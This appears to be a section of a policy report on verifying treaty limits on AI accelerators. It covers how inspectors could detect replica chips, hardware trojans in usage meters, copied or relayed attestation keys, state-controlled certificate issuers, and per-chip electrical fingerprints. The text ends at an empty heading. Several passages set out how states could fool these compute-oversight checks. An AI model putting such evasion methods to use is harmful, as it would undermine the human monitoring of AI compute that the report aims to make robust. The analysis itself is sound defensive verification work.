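A replica needs to match the original only in the properties the inspector tests. The matrix multiplication that Monfared and colleagues ran on the H100 takes 71 milliseconds at peak speed. Its two inputs and one output occupy about 6.4 gigabytes in half precision, less than a tenth of the H100's memory, so a chip with fast matrix units and only 8 gigabytes of memory could pass this test.

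This would let a state avoid some of its worst shortages. A replica for that test could omit high-bandwidth memory, high-precision arithmetic and most of the links to other accelerators. The remaining design would be smaller than a full copy, but it is hard to say whether it would fit on one N+3 die because Nvidia does not publish how much area the omitted parts occupy.

Heat would not matter much in a 71-millisecond test either. A replica drawing 1,400 watts, twice what a server H100 is rated for, would release about 100 joules, enough to warm a kilogram of copper by a quarter of a degree. The board would have to supply the extra current, but the heat would barely affect the cooling system. If the test lasted an hour, the cooling system would have to remove 5 million joules, and the replica would slow down or overheat.

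Inspectors can close most of these gaps with little extra effort by testing more of the chip for longer. Filling 60 gigabytes of memory, as Monfared and colleagues did, rules out a chip with only 8 gigabytes. A copier might respond by using the cheaper memory found in one version of Huawei's Ascend 950, which provides 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second. Reading 60 gigabytes would then take about 38 milliseconds, compared with 20 on a genuine H100. An X-ray might also reveal the cheaper memory, because Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that its modules sit too far from the compute dies to be high-bandwidth memory.

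Running a real training job for several hours across all eight accelerators in an isolated server would test arithmetic, memory, links and cooling together. A replica that passed would have most of the original's useful abilities, and building it would require the state to solve nearly all the problems of making a full copy.

### When the declared chip is the state's own

These difficulties don't protect an inspector who is checking Ascend 950s, because Huawei has the code, the layout and the test programs, and SMIC has the masks. Another production run from the same masks would yield chips that match the declared ones in density, speed, power, rounding and appearance, because they would be the same product. A fingerprint or key recorded at enrolment could still distinguish a registered chip from an unregistered one, but a test that only identifies the chip model could not. Whether SMIC could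 make the extra run unnoticed depends on how closely inspectors monitor the factory.

The state might prefer a cheaper stand-in made from defective dies, which it would already have, so that it could use the good chips elsewhere. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, nearly two-thirds of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would contain a defect. Some of those dies would be dead, and others would run with parts switched off. Mounted in the normal package, both kinds would look right from outside and in most images, and inspectors would need a demanding workload to show that the working ones were slow. The state could also weaken that test by declaring a lower speed for the model from the start, since inspectors would have no independent manufacturer's specification to check it against.

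Some of Huawei's chips are harder to classify. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC compute dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, and says TSMC reportedly made many, though not necessarily all, of the chip's compute dies. If SMIC made the rest, two genuine 910Cs could differ in their silicon. An inspector would need an agreed description of each version at the outset, or the state could claim that any odd chip was just another variant.

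The United States would have a similar advantage over foreign inspectors, because Nvidia is an American company and American authorities could ask for its help with a second version of an H100. TSMC would normally have to manufacture the chip, so the United States would need to mislead the Taiwanese foundry or get its cooperation. This gives China some protection, though perhaps not much, since O'Gara and colleagues observe that the main companies in the chip supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States.

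If a state designed the chip itself, making a second set of masks for an altered version takes much less work than copying a chip it did not design. If the change affects only the wiring, the foundry can reuse the masks for the transistors and replace a few of the masks for the wiring layers above them. The new chip need not be slower or cheaper than the original. It could be a complete Ascend 950 in which one small block, such as the usage meter, no longer works as it does in the agreed design.

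## Hardware trojans in chips that look genuine

An Ascend 950 with a usage meter designed to undercount would contain a hardware trojan. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides a trojan's circuitry into a trigger, which detects a particular state, such as a certain number arriving in a register, and a payload, which then changes what the chip does. In a meter, the payload could be a single gate that stops the counter. Some trojans have no trigger and are active whenever the chip has power.

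Most research on hardware trojans assumes that a foundry or a rogue engineer hides something in a processor, and that a company or an army buys it without knowing. Under a treaty, the chip's owner is the one who might cheat. The inspected state can run any program it likes on its own chips, so it can set off a trojan's trigger whenever no inspector is present.

### Payloads that would matter to a treaty

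To catch a chip that under-reports its work, an inspector has to run a job of known size and compare that size with the chip's own count. The test works only if the trojan is active while the job runs.

A chip altered to accept a forged licence might reject every forgery an inspector tries and accept only the one its owner knows. A chip altered to sign false statements is even harder to catch. Its replies would look exactly like those from an unaltered chip, so the inspector would have to find the evidence in the circuit.

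Undeclared capacity means circuits that the chip doesn't report but the owner can switch on. For example, a hidden way to turn on the 12 spare processing blocks of a server H100 would raise its arithmetic speed by up to 9 per cent, or less if some of the spares are defective. A timed workload would not reveal this, because it shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did in the test.

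### Where a trojan can enter

The engineers who write the chip's code have the best opportunity to insert a trojan, because the code labels the chip's parts and they can search for the meter by name. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, Matthew Hicks of Virginia Tech compares this stage to software and considers it much easier to attack than the foundry. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other companies, and Jason Oberg of the security firm Cycuity says in the same article that buyers learn little about how secure those blocks are. Doctored design software could also add a circuit to every chip design it processes.

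Once the layout file exists, an attacker has only shapes to work with. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) describes who could change the file: someone who intercepts it on its way to the foundry, someone who breaks into the foundry's storage, or a single employee with access to it. None of them needs the rest of the factory to cooperate, because production follows the altered file. Changing the masks or the chemical processing of the wafers normally takes someone inside the foundry or its mask supplier.

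John Hallman of the design-software company Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that there are no openly documented cases of a maliciously implanted hardware backdoor. He added that hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist. Most knowledge about trojans comes from ones that researchers have built or simulated.

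### Published demonstrations

Several of these demonstrations attack the restrictions that a processor places on ordinary programs but not on the operating system. A trojan that lifts these restrictions gives any program control of the machine. Governance functions need the same kind of protection, because an owner's program must not be able to write to the meter.

Early trojans added digital logic to the design code. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes one that gave an attacker complete control of a processor after a single specially written network packet arrived. According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), the smallest earlier digital trojan for lifting a processor's restrictions had 25 gates. That is tiny for a modern chip, but an examiner who knows the intended layout could in principle find the extra gates and wires.

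Adding a trojan to a finished layout is harder. Trippel and colleagues explain that the attacker has to find empty space for the new parts, connect them to a wire that matters, and route the wiring between them. Space is usually available, because designers fill only 60 to 80 per cent of the area with circuits so that the wires will fit. One defence is to pack the gaps with filler that an attacker can't remove without being noticed. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), the same group tested defences of this kind on more than 60 layouts of three designs. Some did not work, and the better ones still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a trojan.

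Yang and colleagues avoided most of the space problem by using an analogue trigger. Their A2 trojan contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches and slowly leaks it. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills and the payload lifts the processor's restrictions. The researchers chose a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs almost never do many times in a row. In the processor they had manufactured, the trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of the area. A digital circuit with the same function needed 91 cells. The trojan delayed the tapped wire by 1.2 picoseconds, while the clock period was 4,000 picoseconds. It worked in all 10 chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off.

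Becker and colleagues altered a few transistors by changing only their dopants, the impurities that determine how each patch of silicon conducts. This fixes a gate's output at one value without adding parts or changing the wiring. They applied the method to a random number generator based on one in Intel's processors, which produces 128 random bits at a time. In the conference version, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), they cut the number of random bits to 32, and the output still passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute. The altered generator also passed the chip's built-in self-test.

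A weakened random number generator could matter to a treaty if accelerators create their own signing keys. If each key depends on only 32 random bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys. A state that knew about the flaw could try 100,000 a second and find any chip's key within 12 hours, then use another machine to sign statements in that chip's name.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants in a chip polished down to its contact layer. Becker and colleagues had expected dopant changes to escape visual inspection. The method takes up to 16 times as many images as imaging a layer of metal wiring. Sugawara and colleagues tested it on a chip from a 180 nm process, whose features are far larger than those of an AI accelerator.

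In the newest demonstration, Dorschel and colleagues swapped standard cells for others that give the opposite output. They worked on complete layouts of Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor core. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version or two in a 28 nm version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The swaps needed no new wiring because the connections of the old and new cells line up, and the two kinds of cell look almost identical in electron microscope images of the chip's back. The researchers simulated the altered processors but did not manufacture them.

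| Demonstration | Change to the chip | Trigger | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital logic | 25 to 91 added cells | Rare events | Extra cells and wires |
| A2 | As little as one added gate, plus wiring | A rare event repeated quickly | One unfamiliar gate where filler should be |
| Dopant change | Impurities in a few transistors | None | None in the wiring, but a difference in brightness at the contact layer |
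| Cell swap | Two or three exchanged cells | None | Almost none in images of the chip's back |

These chips are all small. The A2 processor measures 2.1 square millimetres and the H100 die 814, so the same trojan at its original size would cover less than 0.0002 per cent of an H100. A larger chip could also make an attacker's work harder. Yang and colleagues expect that in a large processor with many copies of the same unit, a trigger might have to tap the equivalent wire in each copy. A meter that counts separately in each of an H100's 132 active processing blocks could pose the same problem for a cheater, who would need to make only one change to a single central counter.

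### Why tests rarely find a rare trigger

Manufacturers test every chip by feeding in signals and checking the output. Becker and colleagues point out that manufacturers choose those signals to exercise the gates they know about, which don't include a trojan's, so a test would set off the trojan's trigger only by luck.

Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion random values a second would need 585 years on average to find the right one, and the chance of finding it in a day of testing is about 1 in 210,000.

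If every chip of the model has the same trojan, the inspector can divide the test among many chips. Ten thousand chips would take about three weeks, which a treaty body might consider worthwhile. But a designer can use a 128-bit trigger with a slightly larger comparison circuit, and the same 10,000 chips would then take about 10^18 years. The inspector also has to guess where the number must arrive and whether it must follow some other event.

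A tester who guesses the trigger may still not notice that it worked. Yang and colleagues observe that most ordinary software runs the same whether or not the processor's restrictions are in force. A test that checks only the result of a calculation would pass a chip whose meter had just stopped. Some triggers also depend on physical conditions. A2 can be tuned to work only at certain temperatures, and Hicks told Semiconductor Engineering that his laboratory has trojans whose triggers differ from one chip to the next.

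Functional testing is much better at finding trojans that have no trigger. A meter that always misses a tenth of the work will fail the first time an inspector runs a job of known size. Dorschel and colleagues concede that their cell swap has a similar weakness, since it would be exposed as soon as a program attempted something forbidden. Hiding it behind a trigger would require replacing significantly more cells. Functional tests are therefore worth running even though they rarely find a hidden trigger, because they force the cheater to add circuitry. Dorschel and colleagues, among others, hope to find that circuitry with images or with measurements of power and timing.

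### When the agreed layout contains the flaw

Nearly all of these studies assume that someone trustworthy produced the layout. Dorschel and colleagues assume the finished design has no trojans, and Trippel and colleagues trust every stage except fabrication. An examiner can then use the layout as the golden reference and look for differences in the silicon. If Huawei designs an accelerator and SMIC makes it, that reference comes from the state under inspection. A trojan could then be in both the layout and the chip, and the examiner would find a perfect match even after imaging every layer.

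A state that designs its own accelerators also avoids the limits that make foundry attacks difficult. The foundry attacker that Trippel and colleagues model cannot enlarge the chip and must finish within the normal production time, usually about three months. They exclude an attacker with unlimited time, who could rebuild the whole design around the trojan, and describe that attack as trivial. A state developing its next accelerator has years, and can reserve space for the trojan and mix it with legitimate circuits. The defence in *T-TER* surrounds important wires with guard wires so that a foundry cannot tap them unnoticed, with an overhead of about 1 per cent, but this does not help when the designer is cheating. Dorschel and colleagues also accept that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything in the chip.

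The United States could use the same method without TSMC's knowledge. The foundry prints the layout it receives, so a flaw in Nvidia's design would reach every chip of that model, including those sold to American customers. This makes a broad backdoor risky for the United States itself.

A state caught with a flaw in its own design could call it a mistake. In *Chip Backdoors*, Maarten Bron of the security laboratory Riscure notes that people can see the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown either as unforeseen results of design choices or as backdoors. An inspector who finds that an odd sequence of instructions resets the meter may never be able to prove that anyone intended it. An agreement could avoid that dispute by ignoring intent and counting every chip with the flaw as unmetered until the state repairs or replaces it.

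### Reviewing the design before fabrication

The main way to find a trojan in the agreed design is to examine the code used to generate the layout. Reviewers can read it, simulate it, or use formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input. For a meter, the property might be that the count rises whenever the tensor units work and that no instruction can lower it. A formal tool considers all 64-bit values together, so it can find a counterexample that reveals a trigger random tests would miss for centuries. Triggers that depend on long sequences of events are harder to find, because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

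A few years ago, Hallman told Semiconductor Engineering that proving a whole chip this thoroughly was too much work and that reviewers should concentrate on the parts under threat. AI has since reduced some of that work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which language models identify what needs protection, list possible attacks, and write tests and formal properties.

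They also tried the approach on NVDLA, an AI accelerator design that Nvidia has published as open source. An automated workflow examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. It found that the module never checks who sent a request, then generated 31 test requests to confirm this. In simulation, the module accepted all 31. Thirty reached the units they addressed, and the workflow flagged these as violations. The other went to an address with no unit behind it.

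This was a real gap in the module, but not necessarily a vulnerability, since another part of a finished chip might block such requests first. Hasan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the module. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the method finds trojans. The gap was plain in the code, because a missing check is a familiar type of weakness and the request format has no field for the sender's privileges. The researchers did not plant hidden triggers and count how many the workflow missed. They also warn that language models can hallucinate, so reviewers must confirm each finding by simulation or proof.

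Design review is also limited because the code a state shows may differ from the code it used. Yang and colleagues mention standard software that converts a layout back into a list of connected gates. A reviewer with both the code and the layout can use it to check that they describe the same circuit. This comparison would miss dopant changes made at the factory, and an analogue trojan such as A2 might not look like a fault in the list of gates. Someone must also compare the finished silicon with the layout.

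A state may refuse to show the chip's design code at all, because the code would give a rival most of what it needs to copy the chip. Designers could make disclosure easier by putting the meter, the keys and the licence check in a small separate block, so that the state could disclose only that block and its connections. Reviewers could then prove much more about the governance functions, but they would still have to rule out undeclared capacity elsewhere on the die and hidden paths that let work bypass the meter.

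### Chinese suspicions about Nvidia's chips

China has raised the same worry about American accelerators. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator sold to Chinese customers. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The notice, quoted by TRT World, referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and to unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It cited no test of the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

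Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial on the company's blog, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches because hackers could exploit them. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but calls a hard-wired kill switch a permanent flaw.

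Chinese buyers have continued to seek Nvidia's chips, including the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. In July 2026 the US government allowed the telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, though Beijing would have the final say (Ferreira, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, 2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under individual Chinese import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that by November hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong without import permission.

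Fear of backdoors may be one reason for these limits, but the limits also protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition. A university with close ties to the Chinese military still bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

Under a treaty that relied on location replies and licence checks, China would have to openly accept the kind of features its regulator complained about. Chinese experts would want to confirm that Nvidia's chips contained the agreed functions and no others, which they can't do from Nvidia's denial alone. They would need access to the design of the governance block, just as American inspectors would need access to the design of Huawei's. Both sides therefore have a reason to exchange designs on equal terms, although Nvidia might resist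 building a licence check into its hardware at all.

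## Keys and certificates as proof of identity

An inspector who has reviewed a chip's design still doesn't know which chip is in the rack. Even if the parties had approved every circuit in the H100, a state could replace the registered H100 under a heat sink with a different chip. Attestation is meant to prevent this by giving each chip a secret that no other chip has.

### One exchange, step by step

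The exchange relies on the same kind of key pair as a signed usage log. Nvidia fuses an identity key onto each GPU, according to its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The vendor then issues a certificate, a short signed file that identifies a public key as belonging to a genuine chip of a particular model and number.

At the site, the inspector sends the chip a random challenge n, such as a 256-bit number. The chip uses its private key to sign n together with a list of measurements m, which are hashes of the firmware it has loaded. Because the inspector picks a new n each time, the state can't replay an old response.

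The inspector uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature, and the vendor's public key to check the certificate. The chip's key and number must also match the register. Finally, the inspector compares the chip's firmware hash, m, with the hashes of the firmware that the parties accepted. Nvidia's GPUs start only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but Nvidia may have signed versions that the agreement does not allow.

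A valid reply proves that something with access to the private key answered after the inspector sent the challenge. Any further conclusion depends on assumptions. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six, including that the factory built the chip as designed, that nobody learned the key during manufacturing, and that someone holding the chip can't extract the key cheaply. Under a treaty, the inspected state holds the chip for years and may also control the factory.

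A valid signature doesn't show that the key is inside the package in front of the inspector, or that only one copy of the key exists. It also doesn't show that the chip's circuitry is unaltered, because a trojan elsewhere on the die can leave the key and the signing circuit untouched.

### What Nvidia's protection covers

On Nvidia's accelerators, attestation is part of confidential computing, a feature that lets a customer rent a machine without exposing data to the machine's owner. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, which shields it from other software on the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia introduced the feature with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that it extends a protected area on the host's processor to the GPU. An inspector's needs differ because the state may be both the machine's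 owner and its customer.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protection is meant to cover "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Their stated goal for basic attacks is that tapping the memory or the connection between GPU and host should not reveal data or code. Cutting into a package to read a key would presumably count as sophisticated. Inspectors should assume that a state laboratory can extract keys given time.

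Nvidia has also made broader claims. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes the company as saying the feature protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A treaty should rely on the narrower statement in the white paper.

According to the white paper, confidential mode also disables the chip's debugging port and, in its full setting, the performance counters. An inspector who wants to use either one would therefore have to test the chip once with the mode on and again with it off.

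### TEE.fail and the vendors' replies

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on server attestation that was published in October 2025. The researchers placed a device between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data into the same encrypted output, so they could recover secrets from the repeated patterns. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, so the attack doesn't require a state laboratory. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000.

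Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With this key they could sign statements for machines that had no protection. The key belonged to the Intel processor, not to a GPU, but Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the host processor, so the researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran work without any of the promised protection.

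Intel and AMD did not promise a fix. Intel's *Security Announcement 2025-10-28-001* (2025) maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, as the company had said about WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so they expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future.

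Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system. A server's owner already has that control. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts it at 15. The post argues that only a data centre's physical security protects the keys. Under a treaty, the data centre's guards work for the state that might want to extract the keys.

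### Copied keys

A state that has a chip's private key can put the key in a replica, or in a small component on a dummy's board, and use the genuine chip elsewhere. The inspector will still receive a valid signature. Challenging every declared unit at the same moment wouldn't expose the substitute, because it answers in place of the genuine chip. Issuing new keys at each visit wouldn't help either, since the inspector would be giving the new key to the substitute.

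The state has to steal each chip's key separately. If extracting a key destroys the chip, the state gains nothing, because it loses one genuine accelerator for each one it replaces. If extraction leaves the chip working but takes a team a day, 100 teams would need almost three years to copy the keys of 100,000 chips.

Keys that leak from the factory are a bigger danger. Flashbots' *ZTEE* explains that manufacturers commonly generate a key outside the chip and then burn it in, so whoever generated the key can keep a copy. A state with access to the saved keys could copy 100,000 of them as easily as any other file.

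The countermeasure is to have each chip generate its own key from electrical noise, using a circuit that lets nobody read or replace the key. This requires a new chip design, so it doesn't help with accelerators already in use. Someone must also check that the factory built the circuit as designed. For existing chips, an inspector can combine the signature with a demanding workload, so that a replica needs real computing power as well as a stolen key. Tee and Happel would replace keys with fingerprints, which a state can't copy as a file.

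### Relayed challenges

A state can also cheat without learning the key by having a dummy relay each challenge to the genuine chip, as it could with a timed workload. A signature is short and takes little computing, so one small device could relay challenges for many dummies.

Timing a chip's reply can show the maximum distance to the genuine chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calculates this as 200 kilometres for each millisecond of one-way travel, based on the speed of light in optical fibre. It estimates that a network of timing servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A radio or satellite signal could travel faster than light does in fibre, so a stricter test would use the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS expects that genuine chips would often fail that test, perhaps more than half the time.

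The state can shorten its own delays by leasing dark fibre, spare cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that this costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A line of about 80 miles would cost at most around $120,000 a month, which a state could easily afford.

An inspector beside the rack can time the reply more precisely, but if the chip's signing time varies by a millisecond, the state could use that variation to hide a relay of up to 100 kilometres.

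Isolating the server is more reliable because the challenge then can't reach a chip elsewhere, but it takes as much skilled work and downtime as it does for timed workloads. Isolation shows only that the key is somewhere inside the shielded machine. A component hidden on the board could hold a copy, so the inspector has to examine the board too.

### A certificate issuer under state control

If Huawei issues the certificates for its Ascend accelerators, the Chinese government could ask it to certify a replica's key under a genuine chip's identification number. The replica's signatures would then be valid, and nobody would have to extract the genuine chip's key or relay challenges to that chip. Chinese inspectors would have the same concern about Nvidia, which is subject to American law.

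Inspectors can block this fraud by storing each chip's public key at enrolment and rejecting any later certificate that gives the chip a different key. At roughly 100 bytes per key, a list of 100,000 keys would take about 10 megabytes. Most of the cost is staff, because inspectors would have to witness the enrolment of every chip and every replacement. The parties could also require both sides to sign each certificate, though either side could then delay new chips by refusing to sign.

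Neither measure helps if the issuer kept copies of the private keys or certified altered chips, so who issues identities matters as much as how inspectors check them. The issuer may also sign the firmware. Inspectors therefore need their own list of approved firmware hashes, and someone has to review each new version before it goes on the list.

### Attestation by timing, without a vendor key

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) implements a form of attestation that needs no secret stored in the GPU. A trusted verifier loads a program onto the GPU, which calculates a checksum of the program's own code. The program uses almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so a modified version should either return the wrong checksum or take measurably longer.

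The verifier sends each of the A100's 108 processing blocks its own random challenge. The program then reads its own code in an unpredictable order and mixes each piece into a running checksum. An attacker who has changed part of the code must redirect the reads to a clean copy, which adds time to every round. The verifier calculates the same checksum independently, then checks the answer and the time taken.

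On an A100, the unaltered program took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The researchers set the limit at 496.4 milliseconds, at which they expected about 0.5 per cent of honest runs to fail and need repeating. When they added a single idle instruction to the program's loop, the fastest run took 496.6 milliseconds, just over the limit. After a successful check, the GPU and the verifier agree on a temporary key to protect the work that follows.

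That result came from a version of SAGE without one of its defences, in which the program rewrites parts of itself as it runs. The rewriting prevents an attacker from running an altered program while calculating the checksum from an untouched copy. With it, the program reached only 75 per cent of the GPU's peak performance, which leaves an attacker spare capacity. Another version restored full use of the GPU, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to calculate the checksum, depending on the processor. Ivanov and colleagues think Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change.

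SAGE was also not designed for the kind of opponent a treaty verifier would face. It assumes the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, but an owner who secretly ran the chip 1 per cent faster would gain about 5 milliseconds, more than twice the margin between the average time and the limit. It also assumes the attacker has no faster GPU. A remote chip 10 per cent faster would finish about 45 milliseconds early, enough for a round trip to a site 4,500 kilometres away. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the checksum so that a remote chip can't save enough time to cover the network delay. An inspector could also isolate the server.

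SAGE's original design runs the verifier inside SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment that the TEE.fail attack later broke. An inspector could run it on a trusted host instead. SAGE would then be useful for older accelerators such as the A100, which predates Nvidia's confidential computing, because it could assure the inspector that a test program was running unaltered. But it assumes the GPU's circuits are trustworthy, so it can't rule out a trojan, and any genuine A100 running at the expected speed would pass. To recognise one particular A100 without a stored key, the inspector has to measure a physical property that differs from chip to chip.

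## Electrical fingerprints of individual accelerators

Two A100s from the same wafer run the same programs at the same advertised speed, but they differ slightly because no factory can control every dimension and dopant atom. Engineers call this process variation. An inspector who can measure these differences could use them to recognise accelerators already in service, including ones whose keys a state may have copied.

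### How small differences become measurable

In *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations*, Li, Fu and Luo (2015) distinguish random from systematic variation. Random variation, such as the exact arrangement of dopant atoms, differs from one transistor to the next. Systematic variation, such as distortion in the lithography lens, makes neighbouring transistors similar. Both affect how fast a transistor switches, so a signal may cross the same circuit slightly sooner on one chip than on another.

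The clock normally hides these differences in delay because it ticks slowly enough for the slowest path to finish, so every working chip gives the same answer. Software can expose them by pushing the chip until some paths fail to finish in time, or by setting up a race between signals so close that a tiny delay decides which arrives first.

Engineers call a chip property used this way a physical unclonable function, or PUF. *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) defines it as a repeatable mapping from inputs to signatures unique to one device. The inspector sends an input, called a challenge, and compares the chip's response with the one recorded at enrolment.

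Like a password, a fingerprint with only one response can be reused by anyone who learns it. For example, Li and colleagues proposed building a small timer into each GPU core and deriving a 256-bit string from 128 of the cores. They concede that anyone who has read the string can store it in a counterfeit chip.

### Timing execution units

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) fingerprinted GPUs from inside a web browser to show that websites could track people this way. Its web page has the GPU draw several points at once. One point requires a slow calculation and the rest require almost none, so the total time depends on which execution unit gets the slow point. The page repeats the drawing with other points slowed down, and a classifier compares the resulting list of times with earlier lists.

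On ten PCs, each with an Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics card, the classifier picked the right machine 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The researchers also swapped parts between two identical PCs with graphics units built into the main processor. Swapping the hard drives didn't mislead the classifier, and swapping the processors moved the fingerprints with them. A treaty inspector needs the fingerprint to follow the chip because a state can move a chip to a different board.

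The method did much worse on volunteers' computers. Given one earlier collection from each of roughly 2,000 devices, it ranked the right device first 5.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the signal was real but far too weak to identify a chip.

### Errors under stress

*G-PUF* (Forlin, Husemann and colleagues, 2020) fingerprints a GPU by its errors rather than its speed. The program runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and needs no hardware changes. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026), a survey of 37 software fingerprints, lists the method as matrix multiplication on an overclocked GPU. When the clock runs too fast, the slowest paths deliver wrong bits, and the pattern of errors depends on the chip.

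Forlin and colleagues report a reliability of 90.09 per cent, which means that about one bit in ten changes between readings of the same GPU. Li and Merchant write in their survey that an average of 55.61 per cent of bits differ between GPUs. The original abstract calls that figure "uniformity", which usually means the share of ones in a response, so it may not measure differences between chips. If the survey is right, a 256-bit response would differ by about 25 bits between readings of one chip and 142 bits between two chips, which leaves plenty of room to set a pass mark between the two.

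Overclocking is a drawback for inspections because the right amount of stress varies by platform, and an operator may reasonably object to a foreign inspector running expensive accelerators outside their limits.

### Races between threads

When threads, the parallel strands of a GPU program, race closely against each other, small delays affect the outcome at normal clock speeds. In a prototype by Laor and colleagues, threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the order in which they obtain it is the fingerprint. On ten Intel graphics units, the method took 150 milliseconds and identified the correct unit 98 per cent of the time.

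In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren compared a similar race with the drawing method on six identical GTX 1650 machines. The race was 16 times faster and, depending on the browser, 1.2 to 1.5 times as accurate. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used a related method that Tee and Happel describe as a race to increase a shared counter. It identified the right device among 500 with 70 per cent accuracy, and its accuracy was stable under various device conditions across more than 2 million fingerprints.

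Tee and Happel adapted the counter race for data-centre accelerators. The inspector sends a number called a seed. In each round, every processing block on the GPU enters one thread, and the seed determines which thread it is and how long it waits before starting. The thread then adds one to the shared counter and records the value it found there. Only one thread can update the counter at a time, so a low value means that the thread arrived early.

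The program warms up the chip, runs many rounds and periodically resynchronizes all the blocks. It then joins the recorded values into one long fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the inspector subtracts them value by value and adds up the absolute differences.

A new seed produces a different race, so a recording of an old answer is useless. Before the chips go on sale, the registrar would record each chip's responses to a list of random seeds, and inspectors would later use each seed once. Inspectors using two seeds a week for five years would need 520. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registering each chip would take about 3.4 hours, although many chips could run at the same time.

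Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 H200s rented through a cloud provider. They ran two seeds ten times each on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they put eight runs in the register and kept two for verification. They then checked whether the registered fingerprint closest to each verification run came from the same GPU.

With one verification run, the answer was right 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). With the better match from two runs, it was right every time (98.5 to 100). The method uses no machine learning, so an inspector could explain exactly why a unit failed.

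These are the most relevant results so far for a treaty, because they come from current data-centre accelerators of a single model. But the intervals are based on repeated runs on 24 chips, so they don't show how well the method would work on 100,000. The task was also easier than an inspector's, because every GPU in the test was in the register and the program only had to choose the closest match. An unenrolled substitute would also have a closest match, and the inspector would have to decide whether it was close enough.

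### Memory-latency maps

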